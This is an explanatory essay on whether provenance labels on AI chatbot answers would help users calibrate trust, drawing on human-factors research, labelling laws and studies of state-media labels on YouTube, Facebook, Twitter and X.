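# Would Provenance Labels on AI Answers Help Users Calibrate Their Trust?

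## What would a provenance label say, and what is calibrated trust?

A provenance label tells people where a piece of content, or the system that produced it, comes from. One example is the country of origin on a carton of eggs. Another is the line that social media platforms put under posts from news outlets that governments fund or control. A similar label beside a chatbot's answer would name the company or country that made the model, or describe the rules, interests or limits that shape what it writes. Supporters hope such labels would help users calibrate their trust, which means believing the system where it deserves belief and doubting it elsewhere. Experiments can test whether labels do this, but the results are hard to interpret without a clear idea of what a given label contains and what would count as success.

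Suppose a student asks a chatbot how many people died when the Chinese army cleared protesters from central Beijing in June 1989, and the chatbot answers that about 300 did, including soldiers. That is the Chinese government's figure. Outside estimates range from several hundred to several thousand. The company running the chatbot could print any of four notices under the answer.

An origin label would read something like "Model made by a company in China". The student would learn who built the system but would still have to work out whether that matters for this question. Someone who knows about Chinese censorship will make the connection at once, but someone who doesn't will get very little from the label. The same label would also appear on answers where the model's origin is irrelevant, such as how long to boil an egg.

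A constraint label, such as "This model follows Chinese government rules on political content", supplies the missing connection by naming a mechanism and, roughly, the topics it affects. The student still can't tell from the label whether the rules changed this particular answer.

An authorship label marks text as "AI-generated". It is nearly useless in a chat window, where the user already knows an AI is answering. It becomes informative when someone pastes the answer into an essay or a news site, where readers might otherwise assume a human wrote it, but it still doesn't identify which AI was used.

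A fact-check label would read "Misleading: this is the government's count, and outside estimates go much higher". It is the only one of the four labels that concerns the claim itself. It leaves out who made the model and why the model gave that number, which the student might want to know before asking the next question. It also needs a checker, and checking works better for a rumour that a million people share in the same words than for an answer a machine has just composed for one person, which it suits poorly.

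Constraint labels cover the widest range of facts, because many things constrain a model. Governments set content rules. China's 2023 regulation of generative AI services, for example, requires output to uphold "core socialist values". Operators, the companies that build a model into their own products, usually write a system prompt, a standing text that the model processes before the user's question. A bank may use one to instruct its assistant never to discuss rival banks. An advertiser may have paid for a recommendation. Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

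These labels differ in how well they identify which answers to doubt. If a label gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the user knows exactly what to doubt, which is anything recent that the model hasn't looked up. "Follows government content rules" applies to a range of topics without clear limits. "The operator has customised this assistant" is true of nearly every commercial chatbot and doesn't identify any particular answers.

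### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting it wrong

The vocabulary for judging labels comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which addressed this problem with pilots and plant operators long before chatbots. Researchers in the field distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey, defines reliance as a decision or action that takes an AI's recommendation into account, and trust as an attitude that feeds into that decision. A clerk may distrust the scheduling software but follow it anyway because the alternative is doing the rota by hand. So if people rate a model as less trustworthy after seeing a label, that alone doesn't establish that they would act differently.

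*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the field's standard treatment. It distinguishes misuse, where people rely on automation in conditions it can't handle, from disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped them. Later writers on AI mostly speak of overreliance, accepting wrong answers, and underreliance, rejecting right ones. Lee and See also argued that trust matters most when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely, as chatbots are for everyone who uses them. They acknowledged that reliance comes in degrees and that treating it as all or nothing is a simplification. The simplification is considerable for chatbots, since a user may accept half an answer or look it up, but nearly every measurement depends on it.

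Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the source is on the question at hand. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* collects several versions of this definition. Some compare the performance a user perceives with actual performance, and others compare the user's trust with the system's trustworthiness. The words "on the question at hand" are important for labels. Besides a correct average level of trust, Lee and See wanted resolution, which means that trust rises and falls with real differences in capability, and specificity, which means that it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the machine as a whole.

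According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the automation literature also requires that calibrated trust be caused by the system's trustworthiness. If a user doubts a Chinese model's answer about 1989 out of a general dislike of China, the doubt is correct but has the wrong cause, and the same user will also doubt the model's arithmetic. An origin label could easily produce doubt that is correct only by accident.

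The same paper points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy the AI is and counting how often people follow it. Much of the evidence on trust calibration is therefore evidence about reliance. On the whole, this focus on behaviour seems useful, since the harm comes from people acting on wrong answers.

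[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "That is no great loss, since behaviour is what does the damage."]

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, describes the goal as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured how often people failed to do this. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. Among cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first decision, overreliance was the share of wrong recommendations that participants switched to, and underreliance was the share of right recommendations that they didn't switch to.

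Discernment is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. It combines both errors, since it equals 1 minus underreliance (the fraction of right answers rejected) minus overreliance (the fraction of wrong answers accepted). A user who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones scores 1, and a user who can't tell them apart scores 0, however trusting or suspicious they are.

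In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played a question-answering game in which they could consult two AIs. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help (underreliance), and the AIs misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct (overreliance). Because the second figure is a share of only the correct first answers, the two figures can't go directly into the sum above. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%, and when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, overreliance went above 10%. People do respond to cues that vary from answer to answer, including misleading ones.

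### A hundred answers

If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, the user accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. One label might make the user warier of every answer, lowering acceptance to 70% for right and wrong answers alike. Another might lower acceptance of wrong answers to 30% and leave acceptance of right answers at 90%.

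| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discernment | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 72 | 18 | 0 | 26 |
| Label that lowers all acceptance to 70% | 56 | 14 | 0 | 38 |
| Label that lowers only wrong acceptance to 30% | 72 | 6 | 0.6 | 14 |

Mistakes here are wrong answers accepted plus right answers rejected. The blanket label reduces overreliance from 18 cases to 14, so it would look successful in a study that counted only those cases. But the user also rejects 16 more right answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right is still four in five.

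That trade is still worth making if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for drug doses but not for film recommendations. In general, for a model that is right with probability *p*, the break-even ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). At 95% accuracy the ratio is 19, so blanket suspicion becomes harder to justify as models improve.

A label fixed to a model is the same on all of that model's answers, so the user can't tell from the label alone which answers are right. The label can, however, help the user decide how much to trust one model relative to another. Suppose a second model is right on only 40 of 100 answers, and origin labels lead the user to accept 90% of the better model's answers and 30% of the worse one's. Over all 200 answers, the user accepts 84 of 120 right ones and 36 of 80 wrong ones. Discernment rises from zero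 to 0.25 overall but remains zero within each model.

So an origin label can help when models differ a lot in reliability, the label reflects that difference, and users know which way to adjust. A fixed label can't sort a model's answers by itself, but a reader can sort them by matching the label to the question. For example, a reader who knows that Chinese rules affect answers about 1989 but not about eggs can apply the label selectively. A constraint label that names the topic supplies some of that knowledge.

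### Two reasons to want a label

Some people want labels because users have a right to know what they are dealing with. On this view, a label succeeds if it is accurate, visible and understandable, whatever users then decide. Others want labels to protect users against error, or against influence by a government or a company. For them, a label succeeds only if it changes what users accept.

In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission says that telling people they are talking to an AI lets them make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". A clear notice more or less automatically makes their decisions better informed, but the claim that they will calibrate their trust is a prediction about behaviour and could be false.

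An origin label that users read but can't use satisfies their right to know without protecting them. Software that flags doubtful sentences might protect users well without telling them who built the model. Evidence that a label fails to improve discernment is therefore a strong objection to the argument from protection, but a much weaker one to the argument from rights, unless the label misleads.

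### What products display and what the law requires

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have long displayed a small notice that the model can make mistakes, and experimenters have tested generic disclaimers of this kind. The brand name works as a rough origin label for anyone who knows which company is behind it, but it disappears when another firm builds the model into its own product, such as an airline's help desk. Even large buyers face this problem. In the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) warns US agencies that when they buy through resellers, what they can find out depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

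A duty to name the maker would most naturally appear in the EU's Article 50, China's labelling measures, California's AI transparency law or US federal procurement policy. None of them requires a visible notice of the maker or its country beside each chatbot answer.

Article 50 covers authorship labels. Providers must design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission wants that exception read narrowly, but it may well apply to someone who deliberately opens a well-known chatbot, in which case they would see no new notice. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Organisations and professionals must visibly label any deepfakes they publish, as well as any AI-written text on matters of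 public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced from the Official Journal in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Within Article 50, it changed only the paragraph on codes of practice. Article 16 of the Act requires something like an origin label. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must put their name and address on the system or its documents. The amending regulation postponed that duty to December 2027 at the earliest, and the duty doesn't cover ordinary chatbots because they aren't high-risk systems.

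China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible notices that content is AI-generated. They also require hidden labels in file metadata, where few readers will look, that include the service provider's name or a code for it. A 2024 notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China comes closer to an origin label. It directs apps to display the name and filing number of the registered model they run on, either prominently or on a product-details page. This information applies to the product as a whole and doesn't accompany each answer.

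Under a 2025 amendment, California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) takes effect on 2 August 2026. It requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure with the company's name and the system's name and version, and to let users add a visible mark identifying the content as AI-generated. The law covers images, video and audio but not text, so it excludes most chatbot answers.

US federal procurement policy comes closest to asking for the contents of a good constraint label, but the answers go to agencies rather than users. Vought's memorandum carries out an executive order of July 2025 and requires contracts for language models to address two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An agency that wants more than the basic documents may ask about system prompts, content filters, any training that took place abroad and in which country, and any changes made to comply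 with another government's regulations. Under one clause, developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Read literally, that makes disclosure to users one way to comply.

Agencies have implemented the two principles unevenly. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers to build them into their solicitations. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, included a similar framework in its June draft, along with US jurisdictional controls on models (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Its final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that by then the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments had mostly disappeared. Contractors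 must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and must tell the government within seven days of any material change that materially increases bias. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, notes that the clause still has requirements on origin and foreign control, though contractors need not pass them down for fully open models. These requirements govern what the government may buy, and a civil servant using the resulting chatbot may never see them.

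## What did state-media labels do to engagement?

Between 2018 and 2023, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter labeled news outlets with ties to governments, and researchers counted the likes, shares and comments that followed. This is the closest thing so far to a large trial of provenance labels. Engagement mostly fell after the labels were added, and it rose after Twitter removed them. But Twitter also changed how widely it circulated the same accounts' posts, so some of the most striking results are hard to interpret.

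### Who got a label

YouTube was the first platform to add these labels. From 2 February 2018, US viewers saw a notice under videos from any news broadcaster that received government or public funding. According to YouTube's *Greater transparency for users around news broadcasters* (2018), the notice appeared just above the video's title and linked to Wikipedia. On Russian state channels it read "funded in whole or in part by the Russian government". The BBC and the American broadcaster PBS also got notices because they receive public money, but YouTube described them as public broadcast services.

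Google, which owns YouTube, gave two accounts of what the notice was for. In 2018 one of its lawyers told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group, "We want people to be on notice that they should be critical". In CPJ's *Tech platforms struggle to label state-controlled media* (2020), a Google official said the company was not trying to dissuade anyone from watching. A fall in engagement might count as success on the first account, but would be a side effect on the second.

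Facebook began labeling outlets as "state-controlled media" in June 2020, starting with about 200 pages (Paul, 2020, *Facebook to apply state media labels on Russian, Chinese outlets*). It based the label on editorial control and treated funding as only one piece of evidence. To avoid the label, an outlet had to point to a law protecting its independence, show that it had procedures to uphold that independence, and produce an outside assessment confirming that both worked in practice (Gleicher, 2020, *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook*). At first, only users in the US saw the label on posts in their feeds, while users elsewhere had to visit the outlet's page to see it. Facebook also blocked these outlets from advertising to people in the US.

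Twitter's labels followed on 6 August 2020, on both profiles and individual posts, with wording such as "Russia state-affiliated media". Twitter's *New labels for government and state-affiliated media accounts* defined the category as outlets whose editorial content a state controls through money, political pressure or control of production and distribution. It named the BBC and NPR, the American public radio network, as outlets that Twitter would not label. Twitter also labelled the outlets' senior staff. Press Gazette's *Twitter labels state-affiliated news outlets and journalists* gives the example of Margarita Simonyan, editor-in-chief of the Russian state network RT, formerly Russia Today.

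The main difficulty with the Twitter evidence is that, in the same announcement, Twitter also said it would stop amplifying the labelled media accounts through its recommendation systems, including the home timeline, notifications and search.

### Missing labels and disputed ones

YouTube applied its rule inconsistently. Shortly after the launch, CPJ found no label on 18 of 37 state-funded outlets. In 2019 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, followed links from the main pages of state broadcasters and found 57 unlabelled channels funded by governments including those of Russia, China and Iran. One belonged to Russia 1, the broadcaster with Russia's second-largest audience. When ProPublica sent YouTube the list, YouTube labelled 35 of the channels at once. It said the other 22 didn't belong to "news publishers" but declined to explain the term. Some of the 22 ran talk shows about current events.

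Facebook's labeling had gaps too, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Facebook failing to label 91% of posts containing Russian propaganda about Ukraine* (2022). On Twitter, Churchill's *Why are Twitter ‘China state media’ labels only applied to Chinese employees?* found at least 11 personal accounts with the China state-media label, some of them belonging to ordinary reporters. None belonged to the non-Chinese editors, anchors and correspondents who worked for the same outlets. Twitter denied that nationality played any part.

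Even a correctly applied label could mislead. Every news outlet in China must have a state sponsor, so Twitter's label covered both the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and Caixin, a commercial outlet that questioned the official Covid-19 death toll in Wuhan in March 2020. Fang Kecheng, a former journalist, considers the label accurate but missing important context, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism. He says that China has no private newspapers or TV stations, but that Caixin and the *People's Daily* are still very different. A reader who discounted both outlets equally because of the label would have become worse at telling them apart.

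Twitter dropped its state-media labels after Elon Musk bought the company. On 4 April 2023 it labelled NPR "US state-affiliated media", as Chappell (2023) reported for NPR in *Twitter labels NPR’s account as ‘state-affiliated media’, which is untrue*. This contradicted Twitter's published policy, and the company soon removed NPR's name from the policy. Within days it changed the label to "Government-funded Media", according to Mollman (2023) in *Elon Musk changes NPR’s Twitter label to ‘Government-funded Media’*. NPR, PBS and the Canadian broadcaster CBC said they would stop tweeting. KPBS's *Twitter removes all labels about government ties from NPR and other outlets* (2023) reports that Twitter removed the labels late on 20 April. Semafor's *Twitter gets rid of labels for media organizations* adds that RT and the Chinese news agency Xinhua also lost theirs.

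### Engagement after the labels arrived

The China Media Project compared engagement with 33 labelled Chinese accounts in the 50 days before and after Twitter's change, excluding tweets with unusually high engagement. Most accounts lost likes and shares. Xinhua, the *People's Daily* and the state broadcaster CGTN each lost more than 20% per tweet, and the *Global Times*, a party tabloid, lost 31% of its likes.

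A few accounts gained engagement on at least one measure. Tweets from Sixth Tone, a state-owned magazine that sometimes covers difficult stories, got 6% more likes but a third fewer retweets. iPanda, which posts almost entirely about giant pandas, gained more than 50% on both measures despite carrying the same label. This is roughly what we would expect if readers considered whether the label mattered for the subject, but it is only one account.

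Liang, Zhu and Li studied the same event in *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (2023), using 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts. They found that sharing fell immediately after the labels appeared and stayed lower, and that it fell most for political content. They attribute the change to the labels.

Facebook's labels also seem to have reduced engagement with posts from Russian and Chinese state-controlled pages. The evidence comes from *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, which combines two randomised experiments with field data from before and after June 2020. The experiments suggest that a label has an effect only when users notice it and think badly of the country it names. They are better evidence of how people respond to a label than of what happened on Facebook.

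The evidence that YouTube's notices had any effect is weaker. Representatives of RT, Al Jazeera and Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, told CPJ they had seen no change in engagement after more than a year under the label. The broadcasters had an interest in the answer, but YouTube offered no figures to check their accounts against. All three platforms told CPJ they didn't track whether the labels worked.

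Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini (2023), in *Look Who’s Watching*, looked at YouTube more closely. They took 88 videos that five state-funded channels uploaded in the three days before and the three days after the launch, choosing the most-commented videos from each day. They then sorted 8,071 comments into supportive, critical and neutral. The share of critical comments moved in different directions:

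| Channel | Funding government | Critical comments before | Critical comments after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jazeera English | Qatar | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| RT | Russia | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| CGTN | China | 25.7% | 28.0% |
| Voice of America | US | 34.2% | 34.7% |
| TRT World | Turkey | 27.9% | 44.8% |

Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that the label gave TRT World's viewers new information, because fewer people knew of its government ties. They also suggest that the label may have challenged the established worldview of RT's regular commenters, who avoided the discomfort by holding on to what they already believed. Likes per view fell on all five channels, but the paper reports a statistically significant fall only for RT, from 18.4 to 7.1 likes per thousand views.

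Both findings are fragile. The paper reports a t-statistic of −1.99 and a p-value of 0.006 for RT's likes, but a t-statistic of that size can't produce a two-sided p-value below about 0.046. The result is therefore borderline at best, and it comes from one of ten such tests.

The comments have a different problem, because over only six days, individual news events could have affected what people wrote. Donald Trump gave his State of the Union address in the first window, fighters in Syria shot down a Russian pilot in the second, and the sample includes videos on both. Viewers of a Russian channel might well have become less critical that week even without a label. Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that only viewers in the US saw the notices, while anyone in the world could comment.

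### When Twitter took its labels down

Twitter removed its state-media labels in April 2023. *X's Unchecked Propaganda* (Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang, 2023), a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, compared engagement before and after the removal for 12 English-language accounts, four each from Russia, China and Iran. Their combined likes and reposts rose 70%, from 2.93 million in the 90 days before the removal to 4.98 million in the 90 days after.

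The number of posts barely changed, from 62,551 in the first period to 63,108 in the second, so engagement per post rose from about 47 to about 79 interactions. The gains were uneven. RT went from 1.3 million to 2.5 million interactions, which accounts for more than half of the total increase. Iran's Press TV gained 97%, while the *Global Times* gained only 26%.

NewsGuard's headline attributes the surge to "a change by Elon Musk", and its report dates the surge from the removal of the labels. Sadeghi and colleagues also describe other changes that could have produced it. Twitter was recommending state media again, and nine of the 12 accounts had apparently bought the paid subscription that ranks posts higher.

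### Separating the label from the reach

You can't tell from the number of likes alone whether a label put readers off or the platform showed the tweet to fewer people. Suppose 10,000 people see a tweet and 1% of them like it, which gives it 100 likes. If a label puts off a fifth of the people who would have liked it, the tweet gets 80 likes. It also gets 80 if the platform shows it to only 8,000 people and 1% still like it.

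In August 2020 Twitter announced that it would label state-media accounts and stop recommending them. A before-and-after comparison can show that engagement dropped abruptly, which makes a slow decline in interest an unlikely explanation, but it can't show how much of the drop each measure caused. The China Media Project acknowledges that this is true of its own figures, and adds that a quieter period for Chinese news could also have reduced engagement.

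Either the labels or the end of Twitter's recommendations could explain why engagement fell more for political tweets. Readers may have cared more about the source when the subject was politics. Twitter may also have been recommending political tweets more than others, in which case ending the recommendations would have reduced their engagement most.

If researchers had view counts for each post, dividing likes by views would help separate the label's effect from the effect of lost recommendations. But an account that is no longer recommended loses strangers first and keeps its followers, who like its posts more readily. Likes per view could therefore rise even while the label was putting people off.

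The events of 2023 are more informative because the two measures ended at different times. *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, examined 42 accounts belonging to RT, CGTN and Press TV. Several accounts that had been losing followers for months began gaining them, almost in unison, around 29 March. Twitter didn't remove the labels until 20 April.

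Other evidence fits that date. On 5 April, Semafor's *Twitter is no longer policing Russian and Chinese state-backed media* (2023) reported that state outlets were again appearing in the top search results. The next evening, Twitter deleted its policy's promise not to recommend these outlets.

So for about three weeks, some accounts still had their labels but no longer had restricted reach, and they grew. This is good evidence that reach mattered, but weaker evidence that the labels didn't, because DFRLab's data end on 19 April and mainly cover followers. Some accounts also kept shrinking throughout, for reasons DFRLab couldn't identify. A better test would compare engagement in those three weeks with engagement just after 20 April. NewsGuard's figures can't be used for this because its "before" period combines the three weeks with the months of restricted reach.

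Klepper (2023), in *Changes at Elon Musk's Twitter have supercharged views*, reports a finding by Reset, a London non-profit, that Russian state media accounts were getting 33% more views after the changes at Twitter. People see a post before they can react to its label, so wider distribution is the more likely explanation for the rise. The absence of labels could still have contributed indirectly, if unlabeled posts were shared more and so reached more viewers.

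Twitter's cut in recommendations probably caused much of the drop in engagement there, and we can't tell from these studies how much the label contributed. Facebook and YouTube are more useful for isolating the label's effect, since neither announced a cut in recommendations alongside its labels. Facebook did block advertising, but Gleicher says the outlets rarely advertised in the US anyway. The Facebook study concludes that labels can reduce engagement, whereas the evidence of any fall on YouTube is doubtful. That difference could come from the labels' wording ("controlled" is harsher than "funded"), from their placement in the feed, or from events in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder were changing what people shared.

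None of these studies sorted the posts into true and false, so even if a label alone had halved engagement, it would be unclear whether readers were avoiding only propaganda or also accurate reports and harmless posts such as panda videos.

### X's country disclosure

A cleaner case came in November 2025, when X (formerly Twitter) introduced an "About this account" panel showing the country or region where an account seems to operate. X infers the location from internet addresses. Many accounts that presented themselves as American turned out to be based elsewhere.

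*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 accounts that claimed a US location and mentioned US politics in their profiles. X's panel contradicted the claimed location for half of them and confirmed it for the other half. The claimed locations came from datasets older than the panel, so an account couldn't escape the study by editing its profile afterwards. The study tracked posts and replies for seven weeks before the change and fourteen weeks after it.

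Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the confirmed accounts to estimate what would have happened to the contradicted accounts without the disclosure. Suppose the confirmed accounts go from 100 posts a week to 90 because the news is slow, while the contradicted accounts go from 100 to 72. A before-and-after comparison of the contradicted accounts would put the disclosure's effect at a 28% fall. But slow news alone should have left them at 90, so the estimated effect is only the drop from 90 to 72, or 20%.

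The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the panel. Nobody can observe that directly, but Chuai and colleagues found no significant divergence in the seven weeks before the panel appeared. The headline figures in the Twitter studies of 2020 had no such comparison group.

Disclosure made the contradicted accounts post 13.1% less. Posting fell by 29.2% among accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% among those in Asia, but barely changed among those in Europe. Chuai and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberate pretence was behind the effect, since an American account in Europe is more likely to belong to someone who really moved. The contradicted accounts also sent 10.3% fewer replies to people in the US, while their replies to people elsewhere did not change significantly.

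The labels had little measurable effect on how much readers engaged with each post. Reposts and replies per post fell by 1.2% (95% confidence interval: −6.7% to +4.6%), so the data are hard to reconcile with an average fall of much more than 7%. Total engagement per account fell by 14.2%, but mostly because the accounts posted less, so the total overstates how much readers' behavior changed.

The disclosure sits on the profile page, and people usually read, repost and answer a post without opening its author's profile. The operators of the accounts had a strong reason to check it, but most of the audience may never have seen it. We therefore can't infer that readers don't care where an account is.

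Users might have reacted to more prominent disclosure, though not necessarily in a useful way. Chuai and colleagues cite research on Weibo, a Chinese platform that shows users' locations beside their contributions as well as on their profiles. Users there took less part in discussions across provinces, and replies became more discriminatory towards other regions.

The study has weaknesses. X had suspended 125 of the contradicted accounts and 14 of the others by the time the researchers checked, and they couldn't tell when the suspensions happened. They argue that there were too few suspensions to change the main result much. Some account holders may also have cut back because they feared suspension, which would be a response to X's enforcement more than to public exposure.

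### What would the equivalent be for AI developers?

The result on X suggests that a provenance label could matter even if readers ignore it, because whoever is labelled may behave differently. Outlets reacted to the state-media labels too. NPR stopped tweeting. Al Jazeera objected to Facebook's wording before Facebook had labelled it, and Maffick, a video company that had received money from a subsidiary of RT, sued Facebook for defamation. These reactions are some evidence that the outlets expected the label to hurt them.

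An AI developer's response to an origin label would depend largely on what the label revealed. The accounts on X cut back when a disclosure contradicted something they had claimed. A company whose name is already on its chatbot has made no claim that an origin label would contradict, so it would have little reason to change. But a firm that sells someone else's model under its own brand might choose a model that its customers would find easier to accept, whether or not the answers were any better.

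Constraint labels seem more promising here because developers can sometimes remove the constraint. A company that had to print "This answer includes a paid recommendation" might give up the payment to avoid the embarrassment. Facebook's rules created a similar incentive, since an outlet could avoid the label by establishing its independence and letting an outsider check it. The incentive is weaker when a government imposes the constraint. A Chinese company can't opt out of Chinese content rules, so it would have to accept the notice, leave the market or hide the connection.

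All of this is extrapolation from social media accounts to companies with lawyers and contracts. Researchers could test it without surveying users by asking labelled and unlabelled models the same questions before and after a labelling duty begins, then comparing how the answers changed.

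## Did state-media labels change what people believed?

Likes don't measure belief, so researchers have run survey experiments in which randomly assigned groups see the same posts with or without a label and rate how accurate they seem. In the most direct test of Twitter's own label, the label had no measurable effect on belief. More conspicuous labels seemed to reduce belief in some studies, but those studies showed people only misleading posts, so we can't tell whether readers got better at telling accurate posts from misleading ones or just became more skeptical of all posts.

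A label can change what someone believes only if they notice it, understand it and decide that it matters for the post at hand. If 30% of readers notice a label, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it think it relevant, the label can influence only 7.5% of readers. Even if each of them lowered their rating by a full point on a four-point scale, the average would fall by only 0.075 points, which a survey with 500 people per group could easily miss.

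### Noticing the label

Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested the tag as Twitter displayed it, in small grey text under the account's name. In May 2022 they recruited 2,555 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, and showed each person 16 tweets. Six appeared under the name of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, three true and three false. The paper's name doesn't suggest a link to China, and hardly anyone recognised it. Only 12.6% said they had heard of it, compared with 12.3% for an outlet the researchers had made up.

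Three groups saw those six tweets with a tag reading "China state-affiliated media", "Serbia state-affiliated media" or "State-affiliated media". A fourth group saw no labels, and a fifth saw fact-check labels only on the false tweets, in larger blue type beneath the tweet.

At the end, participants said which kinds of label they had seen. In the three state-media groups, between 14.6% and 31.3% correctly reported a state-media tag and nothing else, compared with 52.1% for the fact-check labels. The state-media figures probably overstate how many people noticed the tags, because 11% of the people who had seen no labels also reported a state-media tag. Participants had read the tweets, since 84.2% could pick one they had seen from a list. They probably also paid more attention than ordinary Twitter users, who have a whole feed to scroll through.

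The Serbia group's 31.3% is more reliable than the China group's 14.6% because the China group's survey contained two mistakes. One true tweet lacked its tag, and one false tweet from another outlet carried a fact-check label.

YouTube's notice was easy to miss too. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, ran two experiments with the notice, which says that the Russian government funds RT. Participants watched an RT video with no notice, with YouTube's notice below it, or with the same words inside the video frame for ten seconds at the start and end. A control group watched a film about birdwatching. In April 2020, when YouTube's notice was pale grey, 38% of the people shown it reported noticing a label. In July, when it was blue, 51% did. Among people shown the version inside the frame, 75% reported noticing a label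 in April and 71% in July.

Nassetta and Gross credit the new colour for the improvement. It may well have helped, but the July experiment also used a different video and different participants, and it took place the month after Facebook began labelling state media. The comparison between positions is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to each version. It is still imperfect, because people assigned to YouTube's own notice watched on YouTube, where other videos could distract them, while the rest watched inside the survey.

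Training also made people more likely to notice the label in the two Facebook experiments in *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*. Training is easier to arrange in a survey than on Facebook, where, according to *State-controlled media*, a review by the campaign group Accountable Tech, the label in the feed is only a line of small text.

### Understanding it

People can notice a label without taking in its content. In the July experiment, 71% of those who saw the notice inside the frame reported noticing a label, but only 64% then answered that RT was state-funded. That answer came from 51% of people who saw YouTube's own notice and just over 40% of those who saw no notice, so YouTube's notice informed roughly one viewer in ten. In April, Nassetta and Gross had found no measurable effect of the grey version on whether viewers knew RT was state-funded.

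Readers who know who funds an outlet still have to decide what that implies about its accuracy. Betzer and colleagues asked participants beforehand how much they trusted state-affiliated media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. About a third (33.2%) had a moderate amount or a great deal of trust, 43.6% had not very much and 23.2% had none. For the first group, the label could make an outlet seem more reliable.

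Among people who trusted state media, the China and Serbia tags raised the perceived accuracy of false tweets by about 0.12 points on a four-point scale. Betzer and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and testing enough subgroups will produce an effect in one of them by chance, so the result is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because an American could easily read "state-affiliated media" and think of the BBC, which Twitter excluded from the category. Betzer and colleagues suggest trying a different term or explaining this one.

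### Deciding whether it matters

Facebook's state-media label discouraged engagement only when the outlet was controlled by a country people dislike, and it may even have increased engagement for a country they like, such as Canada.

*Can you spot misinformation?*, an unpublished manuscript by Tao and Horiuchi (2023), found something similar for perceived accuracy. According to Betzer and colleagues, it found that labels naming democracies made posts seem more accurate, while labels naming authoritarian countries made no difference. Together, the two studies suggest that a label meant as a warning can work as an endorsement.

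Betzer and colleagues included Serbia because Americans mostly have no strong feelings about it, whereas they tend to dislike China. The tags naming China and Serbia had indistinguishable effects on belief and on trust in the outlet. This is weak evidence that the country doesn't matter, since most participants didn't notice the tag whichever country it named. The comparison also doesn't show what effect a tag would have if it named a country Americans like.

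People who judge a country's media by the country's reputation will often be right about which outlets to trust more. A Canadian public broadcaster is probably more reliable than RT. But readers adjust their trust according to how they feel about the country, and they apply that adjustment to everything the outlet publishes, so a false story from a well-liked country's broadcaster would gain credibility along with the true ones.

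### Changing belief

These are the full results from Betzer and colleagues. Belief is the average accuracy rating for the tweets under the *Global Times* name, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

| Label | Belief in false tweets | Change in belief in true tweets | Recalled only a state-media tag | Recalled only a fact-check label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | (baseline) | 11.0% | 2.7% |
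| China state-affiliated media | 1.99 | −0.009 | 14.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbia state-affiliated media | 1.98 | −0.020 | 31.3% | 1.7% |
| State-affiliated media | 1.92 | −0.064 | 25.2% | 0.9% |
| Fact-check | 1.73 | +0.027 | 3.6% | 52.1% |

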